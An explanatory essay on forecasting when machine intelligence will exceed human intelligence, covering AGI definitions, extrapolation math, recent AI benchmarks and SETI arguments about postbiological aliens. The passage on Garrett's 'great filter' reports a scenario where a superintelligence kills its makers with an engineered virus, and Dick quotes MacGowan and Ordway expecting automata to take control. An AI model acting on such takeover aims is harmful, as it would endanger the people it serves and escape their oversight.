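# Can technological timelines predict when machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence?

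## What is being predicted, and what a timeline can supply

People have tried to predict when machines will become more intelligent than humans for about as long as computers have existed. Many of these forecasts use a timeline. The forecaster takes a series of dated facts, such as the falling price of computation or the growing length of the tasks that software can finish, measures the rate of change, and extrapolates to the year when the trend passes a level chosen to represent human intelligence. Whether this method can predict the date depends on how reliable each step is.

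For example, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The tasks came from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and experienced workers provided over 60,000 judgements of the models' performance. On tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend persists, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030.

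It is easy to redo the step from measurements to date, at least roughly. A success rate cannot climb in a straight line for long, because it stops at 100%, so it helps to work with the odds: successes per failure. A rate of 60% means 1.5 successes for every failure, and 70% means 2.33. The odds therefore grew by a factor of about 1.56 in fifteen months, a pace at which they double every two years or so. Carried forward to the middle of 2030, that gives a success rate of about 93%, inside the range that Mertens and colleagues forecast. (Their own statistical model is surely more elaborate than this.)

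The 2030 forecast by Mertens and colleagues covers only text-based tasks done at "minimally sufficient quality". It does not cover physical work such as wiring a house, or writing as well as a good professional. Quoting 2030 as the year of human-level AI attributes to them a claim they did not make.

### One phrase, several events

"Exceeds human intelligence" sounds like a single event, but forecasters use it for several.

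Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work at or above human level, but definitions differ over which work counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted under human direction, uses "most economically valuable work". The wording, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". Ethan Mollick's definition, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), covers only what a person can do at a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs.

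High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sets a much higher bar. The term comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This must be feasible, but the machines need not have been adopted. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because the combined forecast was 69 years later when Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks.

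In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee, rather than a level of ability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045.

Even after settling on a definition, a forecaster has to choose which stage to predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people widely use it; and when its effects appear in productivity or employment figures. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

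### Ahead and behind in late 2026

These distinctions would matter less if machines improved evenly, passing one threshold soon after another. They have not improved evenly.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach,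 and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the result.

So the machine had help, but the result still came much earlier than most AI researchers expected. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the respondents' combined forecast was an even chance that AI would solve long-standing problems of this kind within 27 years, by about 2050. Their combined forecast for HLMI was an even chance by 2047. The two forecasts are odd together, since a machine that can do every task can presumably solve these problems too. A system well short of HLMI has now done what respondents expected to come after HLMI.

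The shortfall is clearest on easier material. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores describe known weak spots rather than simple questions in general, though most people can answer these questions.

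Results on longer work are similar. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis set 200 tasks modelled on professional practice, each of which would take an experienced person three to eight hours. One task is to check a building's floor plans against its sections and elevations for doors and windows that do not match. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the best model met 56.6% of the harder criteria. The share of projects completed without a fault is presumably lower. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts on ShellBench, a test of everyday errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. In 79.5% of cases, they did not account for a child who needed picking up from school.

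*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that, as of July, AI had passed expert baselines on bounded tasks with clear criteria, while humans kept measurable advantages in long-run reliability, genuine novelty, judging their own certainty, learning from few examples, and physical action. The November proof casts some doubt on the advantage in novelty, but the others seem to hold for now.

Informed people looking at much the same systems therefore give different answers to "when". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history, not a measurement. Mollick's verdict on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost". In an interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI at 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level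 AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Earlier in the year, he had listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the abilities still missing.

Elon Musk took the Riemann proof to show that superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed the world to the singularity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. Neither disputed the proof. Bostrom's definition supports LeCun, because it requires superiority in virtually all domains and the proof covers only one. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also weighs against the singularity claim, arguing that people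 still set the research agenda and have to make sense of what the machines return.

### The four parts of the argument

Every argument from a timeline to a date needs the same four things:

1. a start, which may be an event (the invention of radio, say) or a series of measurements;
2. a rate, meaning how fast the series moves or how long the next step usually takes;
3. a threshold, the value at which the forecaster stops the clock;
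4. a bridge, the claim that a system which crosses the threshold has human-level intelligence.

Mertens and colleagues start from the 60% success rate of 2024, take their rate from the climb to 70%, and use a high success rate at minimally sufficient quality as their threshold. They don't link that threshold to machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and don't need to, because they are forecasting the automation of tasks.

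A timeline supplies a starting point and a rate of progress. The threshold for exceeding human intelligence has to come from either an estimate of the brain's computing power or a decision about which tasks count. Connecting what the timeline measures to intelligence requires an argument about what intelligence is, and more data of the same kind will not settle that argument. A timeline with accurate data can still give a worthless date if it measures the wrong thing.

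### How far a wrong threshold moves the date

Most of the trends in this field are exponential, or their users take them to be. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, *D*, then stays constant. If the quantity stands at *N* today, after *t* years it stands at

*N* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

To find when it reaches a threshold *T*, set this equal to *T* and solve for the time:

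*t* = *D* × log₂(*T*/*N*)

The expression log₂ counts doublings: log₂(8) is 3, because three doublings turn 1 into 8. Now suppose that the forecaster has the threshold wrong, and that the true value is *F* times as large. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the new waiting time is

*D* × log₂(*F* × *T*/*N*) = *t* + *D* × log₂(*F*)

The date moves by *D* × log₂(*F*), regardless of the starting value and the original threshold. If the true threshold is lower, *F* is less than 1, so the logarithm is negative and the date comes sooner.

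| Threshold too low by a factor of | Doublings added | Delay if *D* is 6 months | Delay if *D* is 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 years | 40 years |

Exponential trends appeal to forecasters because a large error in estimating the required computation may shift the predicted date only slightly. Nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand how much computation a human-level machine needs, but a thousandfold error shifts the date by only about ten doubling times (2^10 = 1,024). Whether that is a small correction depends on how long each doubling takes.

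For the workplace tasks, the same two measurements give different dates depending on the success rate required. If the odds of success double every two years, as in the rough estimate above, the success rate reaches 90% in 2029. But an employer may want 99%, which means 99 successes per failure instead of 9. That is an 11-fold increase in the odds, which takes almost seven more years, until 2036. Reaching 99.9% takes until about 2043.

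The formula does not account for two kinds of error. The first is a mistake in the rate, which lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally and so shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further off. If the second measurement had been 72% instead of 70%, the doubling time would fall from 2.0 years to 1.6, and the date for 99% would move from 2036 to 2034. The second is a mistake in the bridge, which no value of *F* can represent. No number of doublings in the odds of success at text-based tasks would produce a robot that can wire a house.

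### Past cases, missing cases and middle dates

Some forecasters have no trend to extend, so they use a reference class, a set of past cases from which they estimate the odds or timing of a new one. The choice of class can determine the forecast. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues, who cite both cases, think historical analogies are of limited value here because AGI has no precedent.

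A reference class can also mislead through a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some cases could have been observed. For example, the average delay between idea and working machine in a list of famous inventions may indicate how long success takes, but it cannot give the odds that a new idea will succeed, because the list leaves out the ideas that failed. Surveys have a similar problem if people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it.

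Most dates that forecasters publish are medians. One person's median forecast is the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and a group's is the middle answer among its members. Neither is a prediction that the event will happen in that particular year. Grace and colleagues calculated their 2047 date for HLMI slightly differently. They fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The averaged curve reached 10% in 2027, so HLMI arriving twenty years earlier than 2047 would not have shown the forecast to be wrong.

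The 2047 figure is also conditional, since respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. This condition points to a distinction that arguments about timelines often blur, between claiming that machine intelligence is possible, that it will come, and that it will come by a given date. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for the first claim on the ground that the brain is itself a mechanical system, which other materials should be able to imitate. The second claim is stronger, because people might run out of money or ideas, or might decide to stop; in October 2025 hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The third is stronger still, and it is the only one on which a rate of progress bears directly.

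A forecast of when machines will exceed human intelligence depends partly on how likely they are to do so at all. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that it ever happens and thinks that, if it does, it is as likely to happen before 2050 as after. Her chance for 2050 is then 35%, and her median forecast is some way after 2050. If she gave less than a 50% chance that it ever happens, she would have no median date.

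## The SETI argument that thinking machines follow soon after radio

One of the shortest timelines for machine intelligence comes from Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California. Humans had radio by about 1900 and computers by 1945, and Shostak expects thinking machines within a few centuries of radio at most. SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mainly through signals or other traces of technology. Shostak reasons that if other species develop as humans have, almost any civilisation that a telescope can find will already consist of machines.

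Shostak based his argument on a forecast of AI on Earth, so using it to predict when AI will arrive here would be circular. That applies to the inference that if thinking machines regularly follow radio within two or three centuries, ours should arrive by 2200 at the latest. His conclusion about aliens would also hold for almost any date he put in, so it doesn't support a particular one.

### Shostak's timescale argument

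Shostak presented the argument at the International Astronautical Congress in Daejeon, South Korea, in October 2009, and published it the following year in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. Shostak (2009), in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, warned that searches of Earth-like planets may be "chasing a very short-lived prey". Written out step by step, the timescale argument runs as follows:

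1. A species becomes detectable when it invents radio and starts to transmit.
2. Humans had radio around 1900 and computers by 1945.
3. Humans will build thinking machines within a few hundred years of inventing radio.
4. Other technological species develop at roughly the same pace.
5. The machines last far longer than the biological civilisations that built them.
6. Most detectable intelligence is therefore artificial.

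Shostak has given different estimates of the gap between radio and thinking machines. *Looking for E.T.?*, a news article about the 2010 paper, quotes him as saying "at most only a few hundred years". He gave a shorter estimate in Motherboard's *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots*, with fifty years from radio to computers and probably another fifty to a hundred from computers to AI. Counted from 1900, that puts AI between 2000 and 2050.

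His evidence that other species resemble us is the human example, which he acknowledges in Marketplace (2010) with the proviso "at least if we're any example". He gives specific reasons for expecting machines to last: they can repair themselves, need neither water nor air, and can settle wherever they find energy and raw materials, such as near hot young stars or the centre of the galaxy.

Shostak wanted SETI to spend up to a tenth of its observing time on places like these, according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar research. A loose argument can justify that modest share, since at least nine tenths of the time would still go to Earth-like planets. He has also bet dozens of astronomers a cup of coffee that the first alien signal will come from artificial life. According to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*, he admitted that one version of the argument,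 given at a conference in Chicago, was "a very speculative talk".

### Dick's postbiological universe

Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, reached a similar conclusion six years before Shostak's congress paper. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) argued that we may live in a postbiological universe, one in which most intelligence is artificial. His argument is longer than Shostak's and rests on premises about how old alien civilisations could be, how long they last, and how culture changes them.

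To estimate the maximum age, Dick worked forward from the Big Bang, which he dated to 13.7 billion years ago. The oldest Sun-like stars formed perhaps 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, then the first intelligent species appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. For our own galaxy, whose stars are younger, he put the date at four to five billion years ago. He cites other astronomers' estimates, which range from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years. Any of these ages is long enough for his argument, because culture can transform a species within thousands of years.

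How long civilisations last is much less certain. Dick calls this lifespan *L*, after a term in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy. Humanity is the only known example, and it had used radio for about a hundred years when he wrote, so *L* is at least 100. A comet or asteroid large enough to bring down civilisation may hit every 300,000 years or so, and mass extinctions come every few tens of millions of years. If a civilisation can survive those, perhaps by moving some of its members into space, *L* could reach billions of years. Dick also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 70% chance of lasting another five centuries.

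The argument depends mostly on its premise about culture. According to Dick, the human brain has not changed in size or structure for 100,000 years, while culture has changed enormously, so any large future gain in intelligence will come from technology. He turns this into what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which states that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He thinks a society that passes up the chance to improve intelligence endangers itself, because its competitors may take it.

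Dick then sorts civilisations by lifetime. If they typically last less than 100 years, they are biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years he expects hybrids of human and machine, and above 1,000 years he expects machines to have almost certainly taken over. He concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological, by dividing the thousand years of the biological stage by the billion years over which civilisations have existed. This estimate depends on the billion-year figure. If a typical civilisation lasts a million years, the biological share is one in a thousand, and if it lasts 10,000 years, the share is one in ten.

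Applied to Earth, these stages give a forecast that spans nine centuries. Counting from radio in 1900, humans entered the hybrid stage in 2000 and will almost certainly have given way to machines by 2900. Dick also allows the count to start with electronic computers, which he treats as arriving at almost the same time as radio, but this makes both dates 45 years later.

### Schneider's short window observation

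The philosopher Susan Schneider calls her version of this argument the "short window observation". According to Motherboard, it holds that any society that can transmit radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), Schneider wrote that the shift from biological to postbiological intelligence may take only a few hundred years, judging by human experience, "the only example we have".

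She uses "postbiological" more broadly than Dick does. She would include a creature that became superintelligent by enhancing its own brain tissue, although she says many people would not call it an AI. So a civilization could become postbiological at the end of her short window without having built a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, concluded that the most sophisticated civilisations will be postbiological. In an interview with the university magazine UConn Today, *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015), she was asked whether first contact would be with something artificial. She answered that the first alien life we discover will probably be microbes, and that her claim is only about the most advanced civilisations. She also said that older civilisations may be vastly smarter than us "insofar as they survived their technological maturity."

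| | Whom the conclusion concerns | What it claims | Time allowed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shostak | Civilisations that we could detect | Most are machines | At most a few hundred years after radio |
| Dick | Intelligent life in the universe as a whole | Most is artificial, if civilisations typically last over 1,000 years | A few hundred to a few thousand years |
| Schneider | The most advanced civilisations | They are postbiological, and tend to be superintelligent | Perhaps a few hundred years |

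Schneider's claim is the easiest to defend. It would hold even if only one civilisation in a thousand ever built a superintelligence, because that one would presumably be the most advanced. We therefore can't infer from her claim whether humans will build one.

Shostak's claim is harder to defend than Dick's, because it requires the machines to keep giving off signals. Dick doubts that they would. He thinks postbiological intelligences would be more likely to receive messages than to send them. Suppose a species uses radio for 200 years before machines replace it, and the machines then last a million years but produce detectable signals in only one year out of every 10,000. They are audible for about 100 years in all, half as long as their makers were. Most of the civilisations that a radio telescope could pick up would then be biological, even though machines made up nearly all the intelligence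 in the galaxy. (The astronomer Michael Garrett has since argued that the detection window, the period during which a civilisation gives off signs that our present instruments could detect, may last only decades.)

The start of the detectable period is doubtful too. Schneider points out that Earth's radio and radar signals are fairly weak and quickly blend into the natural noise of the galaxy, so a species may have radio for a long time before anyone could detect it. That delay would shorten the biological part of the detectable period, which supports Shostak's conclusion about aliens, but it also makes the invention of radio a less natural starting point for the timeline.

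### Where the date for Earth came from

Only the first interval in Shostak's timeline, the roughly 45 years from radio to computers, has been observed. Thinking machines did not exist when he wrote, so the length he gave for the second interval, from computers to thinking machines, was a prediction based on the work of AI and computing forecasters.

In 2010 Shostak extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and expected consumer computers to match the processing power of a human brain by 2040. In the Chicago talk he relied on AI researchers who predicted that machines would overtake humans within 20 to 50 years. In a 2016 talk reported by Live Science, he discussed Ray Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity and said that 2100, 2150 or 2250 would do just as well.

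Dick says he begins with "what experts see happening on Earth". His experts include Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would become as complex as people within a century. Tipler wrote in 1994 that a machine as intelligent as a human being was "thirty-odd years" away, or about now.

A little algebra shows why the argument cannot give the date back. Call the year in which machine intelligence arrives on Earth *T*, and the gap between radio and machine intelligence *g*. Then

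*g* = *T* − 1900

Shostak had to estimate *T* to find the human value of *g*, so adding *g* to 1900 just returns his estimate. If *T* is Kurzweil's 2045, for example, then *g* is 145 years, and adding 145 to 1900 gives 2045 again. The sum would provide new information only if *g* came from another source, such as the records of a civilisation that had already been through the change.

The forecasts Shostak borrowed also had problems. According to Live Science, by the time of the 2016 talk people were already making fairly cheap devices with more computing power than a human brain. If that is right, the hardware arrived more than twenty years earlier than Shostak forecast in 2010, but without thinking machines. Either the estimate of the brain's power was too low, or processing power is a poor measure of how close a machine is to thinking. Shostak's argument depends on when machines will think,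 which even an exact date for the hardware would not have established.

Shostak was trying to decide where to point telescopes, so none of this is a mistake on his part. For that purpose, he could more or less accept AI forecasters' predictions without examining them further.

### One civilisation, and a choice of clocks

The claim that other species develop at the human pace rests on a sample of one. In *Cosmos and Culture*, where Dick's paper reappeared, Dick and Lupisella (2009) acknowledge that we know of culture on only one planet, and that the study of cultural evolution has long lacked a robust theory even there. They describe the postbiological universe as "one specific scenario" of what might follow from taking culture seriously.

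A single history cannot show whether 45 years from radio to computers was fast, slow or typical. Military spending during the Second World War funded several of the first electronic computers. A species at peace might have taken a century longer to build them, or might have used the money it saved to build them sooner. Formal rules for reasoning from one case exist, but they give very wide ranges.

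A single history is also not enough to determine which event to count from. SETI researchers count from radio because it makes a civilisation detectable, a reason unrelated to how machine intelligence develops. Someone more interested in machines might count from the 1830s, when Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that he never completed. A historian of knowledge might prefer printing or writing. The table below gives the gap between each of these starting points and machine intelligence, assuming it arrives in 2047, the even-chance date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, or in 2250, the latest year Shostak mentioned.

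| Starting event | Approximate date | Gap if machines arrive in 2047 | Gap if machines arrive in 2250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3200 BC | 5,250 years | 5,450 years |
| Gutenberg's press | 1450 | 600 years | 800 years |
| Babbage's design | 1837 | 210 years | 410 years |
| Radio | 1900 | 150 years | 350 years |
| Electronic computers | 1945 | 100 years | 300 years |

Each row fits human history perfectly because its dates come from human history, but the rows give different predictions for other species. If a species has just invented radio, 5,000 years after it invented writing, counting from writing puts its thinking machines a few centuries away at most, and counting from radio puts them 150 to 350 years away. If the species had instead taken 20,000 years to get from writing to radio, counting from writing would mean its machines should have appeared long ago, while counting from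 radio would still put them 150 to 350 years away. A second civilisation would help a great deal, since we could see which of the gaps had stayed roughly the same.

Radio has some causal connection with computers, since engineers developed the vacuum tube largely for radio and telephone equipment, and early electronic computers used thousands of them. But Babbage planned to compute with gears, and some working computers of the early 1940s ran on telephone relays. A species could plausibly build computers before it transmitted a radio signal, or use radio for millennia without computing anything. The interval between radio and machine intelligence might be negative or very long for such a species, so the human interval would not help predict it.

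### Why the conclusion about aliens barely depends on the gap

Even a perfectly sound version of the argument would not help with the date on Earth. Suppose that a civilisation lasts for *L* years after it invents radio, and that machines replace its biological members after *g* years. The share of its life in which machines dominate is

1 − *g*/*L*

If a civilisation lasts a million years after inventing radio, it has thinking machines for 99.98% of that time if they arrive 200 years after radio, 99.8% if they arrive after 2,000 years, and 98% if they arrive after 20,000 years. In all three cases, a signal from a random moment in that period would probably come from machines.

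Counted from 1900, the three gaps of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 years put machine intelligence on Earth in 2100, 3900 or 21900. The SETI argument's conclusion holds equally well for all three gaps, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Observations would not help much either. Suppose SETI picked up signals from a hundred civilisations, each with a million-year lifetime and each caught at a random moment, and all hundred turned out to be machines. If the usual gap between radio and thinking machines is 200 years, the chance of this result is 0.9998 to the power of 100, or 98%. If the gap is 2,000 years, the chance is 82%. The result would therefore favour the shorter gap by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. It would be stronger evidence against a gap of 20,000 years, for which the chance is 13%, but that gap would put thinking machines on Earth around the year 21900, and few people who worry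 about AI timelines are considering dates that late.

The gap matters more when civilisations are short-lived:

| Lifetime after radio | Machine share if the gap is 200 years | If it is 2,000 years | If it is 20,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 98% | 80% | 0% |
| 1 million years | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 99.99998% | 99.9998% | 99.998% |

The first row is plausible, since Shostak himself once suggested 10,000 years as a conservative average for how long a civilisation uses radio. With lifetimes like that, a gap of 20,000 years between radio and thinking machines would mean that no civilisation survives long enough to become artificial. The conclusion that most aliens are machines then depends on the gap being short, and the only evidence for a short gap is a forecast about Earth. With long lifetimes, the conclusion holds almost regardless of the gap. In either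 case, a forecaster cannot use the conclusion about aliens to predict when machine intelligence will arrive on Earth.

### Species that never build the machines

The arguments so far assume that the change comes eventually, but it may not. A technological species might destroy itself first, which is why Schneider's proviso about surviving technological maturity matters. It might also stop advancing. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours a galaxy with a modest number of civilisations, where either none has the technology for astronomical-scale engineering or none wants to do it. A limit on space engineering would not necessarily limit machine intelligence, but Dick assumes steady technological progress over millions of years, and that assumption may not hold.

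Smithsonian magazine mentions scientists who argue that machines can become only as smart as their designers. That claim has held up poorly as a general rule, as the Riemann proof shows. It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that engineers will take a very long time to reproduce some human abilities.

A species might also decide not to build machines that surpass it. In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, whom Dick quotes, thought a society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to take control. The only way to prevent this, they wrote, was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. Dick accepts that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated moral resistance to replacing the species, but he replies that this resistance may fade over the long term as the Intelligence Principle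 takes hold.

That reply is weaker than it looks. Dick's everyday evidence for the principle is that people and societies pursue knowledge because it gives them an advantage. This is true, but a society can want an advantage over its neighbours without wanting a successor, and if it feared being replaced, the same motive could lead it not to build thinking machines. Competition might push it to build them anyway if a rival were doing so, though a single planetary government or a treaty that held would remove much of that pressure. The clause "to the extent intelligence can be improved" also makes the principle hard to test, because a defender can always say that a species that failed to improve its intelligence was unable to. And the principle includes no rate of improvement, so even if it is true, it cannot be used to predict when thinking machines will appear.

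The conclusion about aliens can survive these objections too, which makes it even less useful for predicting our future. Suppose that only one civilisation in ten ever builds thinking machines, and that the machine civilisation lasts a million years while the other nine last 10,000 years each. Machines would then account for about 92% of all the years of civilisation (1,000,000 out of 1,090,000). Shostak would probably be right that a signal we detected came from machines, provided that they were no harder to hear. Yet a typical species with radio would have only a one-in-ten chance of ever building a thinking machine.

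In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, Dick (2008) lists his assumptions: that intelligence drives cultural evolution, that human-level AI is possible, and that culture makes progress over the long term. He grants that the argument lacks "deductive rigour", but adds that the same is true of the argument that aliens exist. This concession is hard to reconcile with his description, a few paragraphs earlier, of a postbiological universe as seemingly inevitable. An admission in the 2003 paper matters more for forecasting machine intelligence, because setting a date for it means predicting cultural evolution. Dick wrote there that without a theory of cultural evolution on Earth, we cannot predict the cultural evolution of our own species even in the near future.

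### Soon on a cosmic scale

The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on a precise date. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio make this case in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They note that some people expect machines to dominate within decades and others within centuries, but that either period is very short compared with the time evolution took to produce humans. They also expect machines to surpass humans for a reason that doesn't depend on forecasts, which is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of living brains but not of electronic computers.

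This supports a claim such as "if machine intelligence is possible, and a technological species keeps trying, it will probably arrive soon on a cosmic scale". That claim is useful to astronomers because if a typical species took a hundred million years to build machine intelligence, its biological phase would be long enough to matter to them, and Rees and Livio think it is not. But on a cosmic scale, both 2040 and the year 12000 would count as "soon". If the 4.5 billion years of Earth's history were squeezed into a single day, 10,000 years would pass in a fifth of a second. Rees and Livio also offer a narrower guess, that machines may overtake humans within one or two more centuries, but the cosmic comparison does not favor that guess over ten centuries or fifty.

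Progress since 2010 has made Shostak's premise about humans more plausible. When he published his article, the case for thinking machines within a few hundred years of radio rested mostly on expert opinion and trends in computing power. AI systems have since passed expert baselines on many bounded tasks and done original work in mathematics. If "a few hundred years" means three hundred, the premise allows until 2200. Someone who rejects it now has to believe that the remaining shortfalls will take more than 170 years to overcome, or that people will stop trying. Both are possible, though the first looks much less likely than it did in 2010.

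Shostak's tighter version puts AI 100 to 150 years after radio, so it can be tested by 2050, close to the surveyed researchers' date of 2047. This agreement is not independent support, because both dates come from people's judgements about AI. Astronomers can reasonably use recent AI progress to update their views about aliens, but a forecaster who wants a date for Earth can use the same measurements of AI systems directly.

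## Whether the silence of the sky says anything about the date

Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations for more than 60 years and have not confirmed one. Shostak used a forecast of AI to draw conclusions about aliens, so his argument could not give a date for Earth. The silence, however, is an observation and does not depend on a forecast. If thinking machines usually arrive soon after radio, and if their arrival makes a civilisation disappear from view, a silent sky might be a sign that ours will arrive soon.

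### Civilisations that AI ends early

The Drake equation estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are transmitting at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of habitable planets per star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and technology, and *L*, the number of years a civilisation transmits. The product of the factors other than *L* is the rate at which new transmitting civilisations appear, so *N* is that rate times *L*. Similarly, if one customer enters a shop every minute and each stays for ten minutes, there are about ten customers inside at any one time.

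Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, estimated that one new technological civilisation arises in the galaxy per century. He multiplied about 0.1 a year for the astronomical terms by 0.1 for the biological ones. He considers the biological figure highly optimistic because biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. He also proposed that AI ends most civilisations within 100 to 200 years of their becoming technological, which would leave one or two in the galaxy at a time.

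Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so a species acquires dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups may turn AI into a weapon and set off a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence may regard its makers as a waste of energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett bases the 100 to 200 years on a forecast about Earth. He cites predictions that machines could surpass humans within a few decades, and expects self-sustaining settlements on other planets to take many decades or even centuries.

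The failure to detect any civilisations is consistent with there being only one or two, as he notes, but also with civilisations lasting much longer than he estimates. One of the surveys he cites, by the Breakthrough Listen project, covered 1,327 nearby stars. If civilisations transmitted for a million years each, his rate would put 10,000 of them among the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars, or at most one for every ten million stars. The chance that the survey included even one of them would be about 1 in 7,500. Real searches do somewhat better, because a telescope can also pick up very strong transmitters far behind its target. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) write in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that most people who search for signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

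### The detection window

Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, dropped the assumption that civilisations die young. He argued that the detection window matters instead, and that it may close long before a civilisation ends. Carl Sagan had suggested in 1973 that a civilisation would become undetectable to us after about a thousand years, a figure he based on past human progress (*Don't Blink*, 2025). Garrett made this time depend on how fast technology grows. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) gives a shorter version of the same model.

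Let *K* stand for a civilisation's level of technology, and suppose that it grows exponentially from a starting level *K*₀ at a rate *α*:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × e^(*αt*)

Our instruments can detect technologies between a lower level, *K*min, and an upper level, *K*max. Anything below *K*min is too faint, and anything above *K*max uses physics we do not know how to look for. The civilisation reaches the lower level after ln(*K*min/*K*₀)/*α* years and the upper one after ln(*K*max/*K*₀)/*α* years. Subtracting the first time from the second removes *K*₀ and leaves the detection window:

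*τ* = ln(*K*max/*K*min)/*α*

Since *α* is ln(2) divided by the doubling time, the window also equals the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*K*max/*K*min). The same formula gives the time an exponential trend takes to rise from a starting value, *K*min, to a threshold, *K*max. Garrett assumes that a technology improves by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times. The last column below uses his rate of one new civilisation per century.

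| Growth of technology | Doubling time | *α* per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (pre-industrial) | 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years | 20 |
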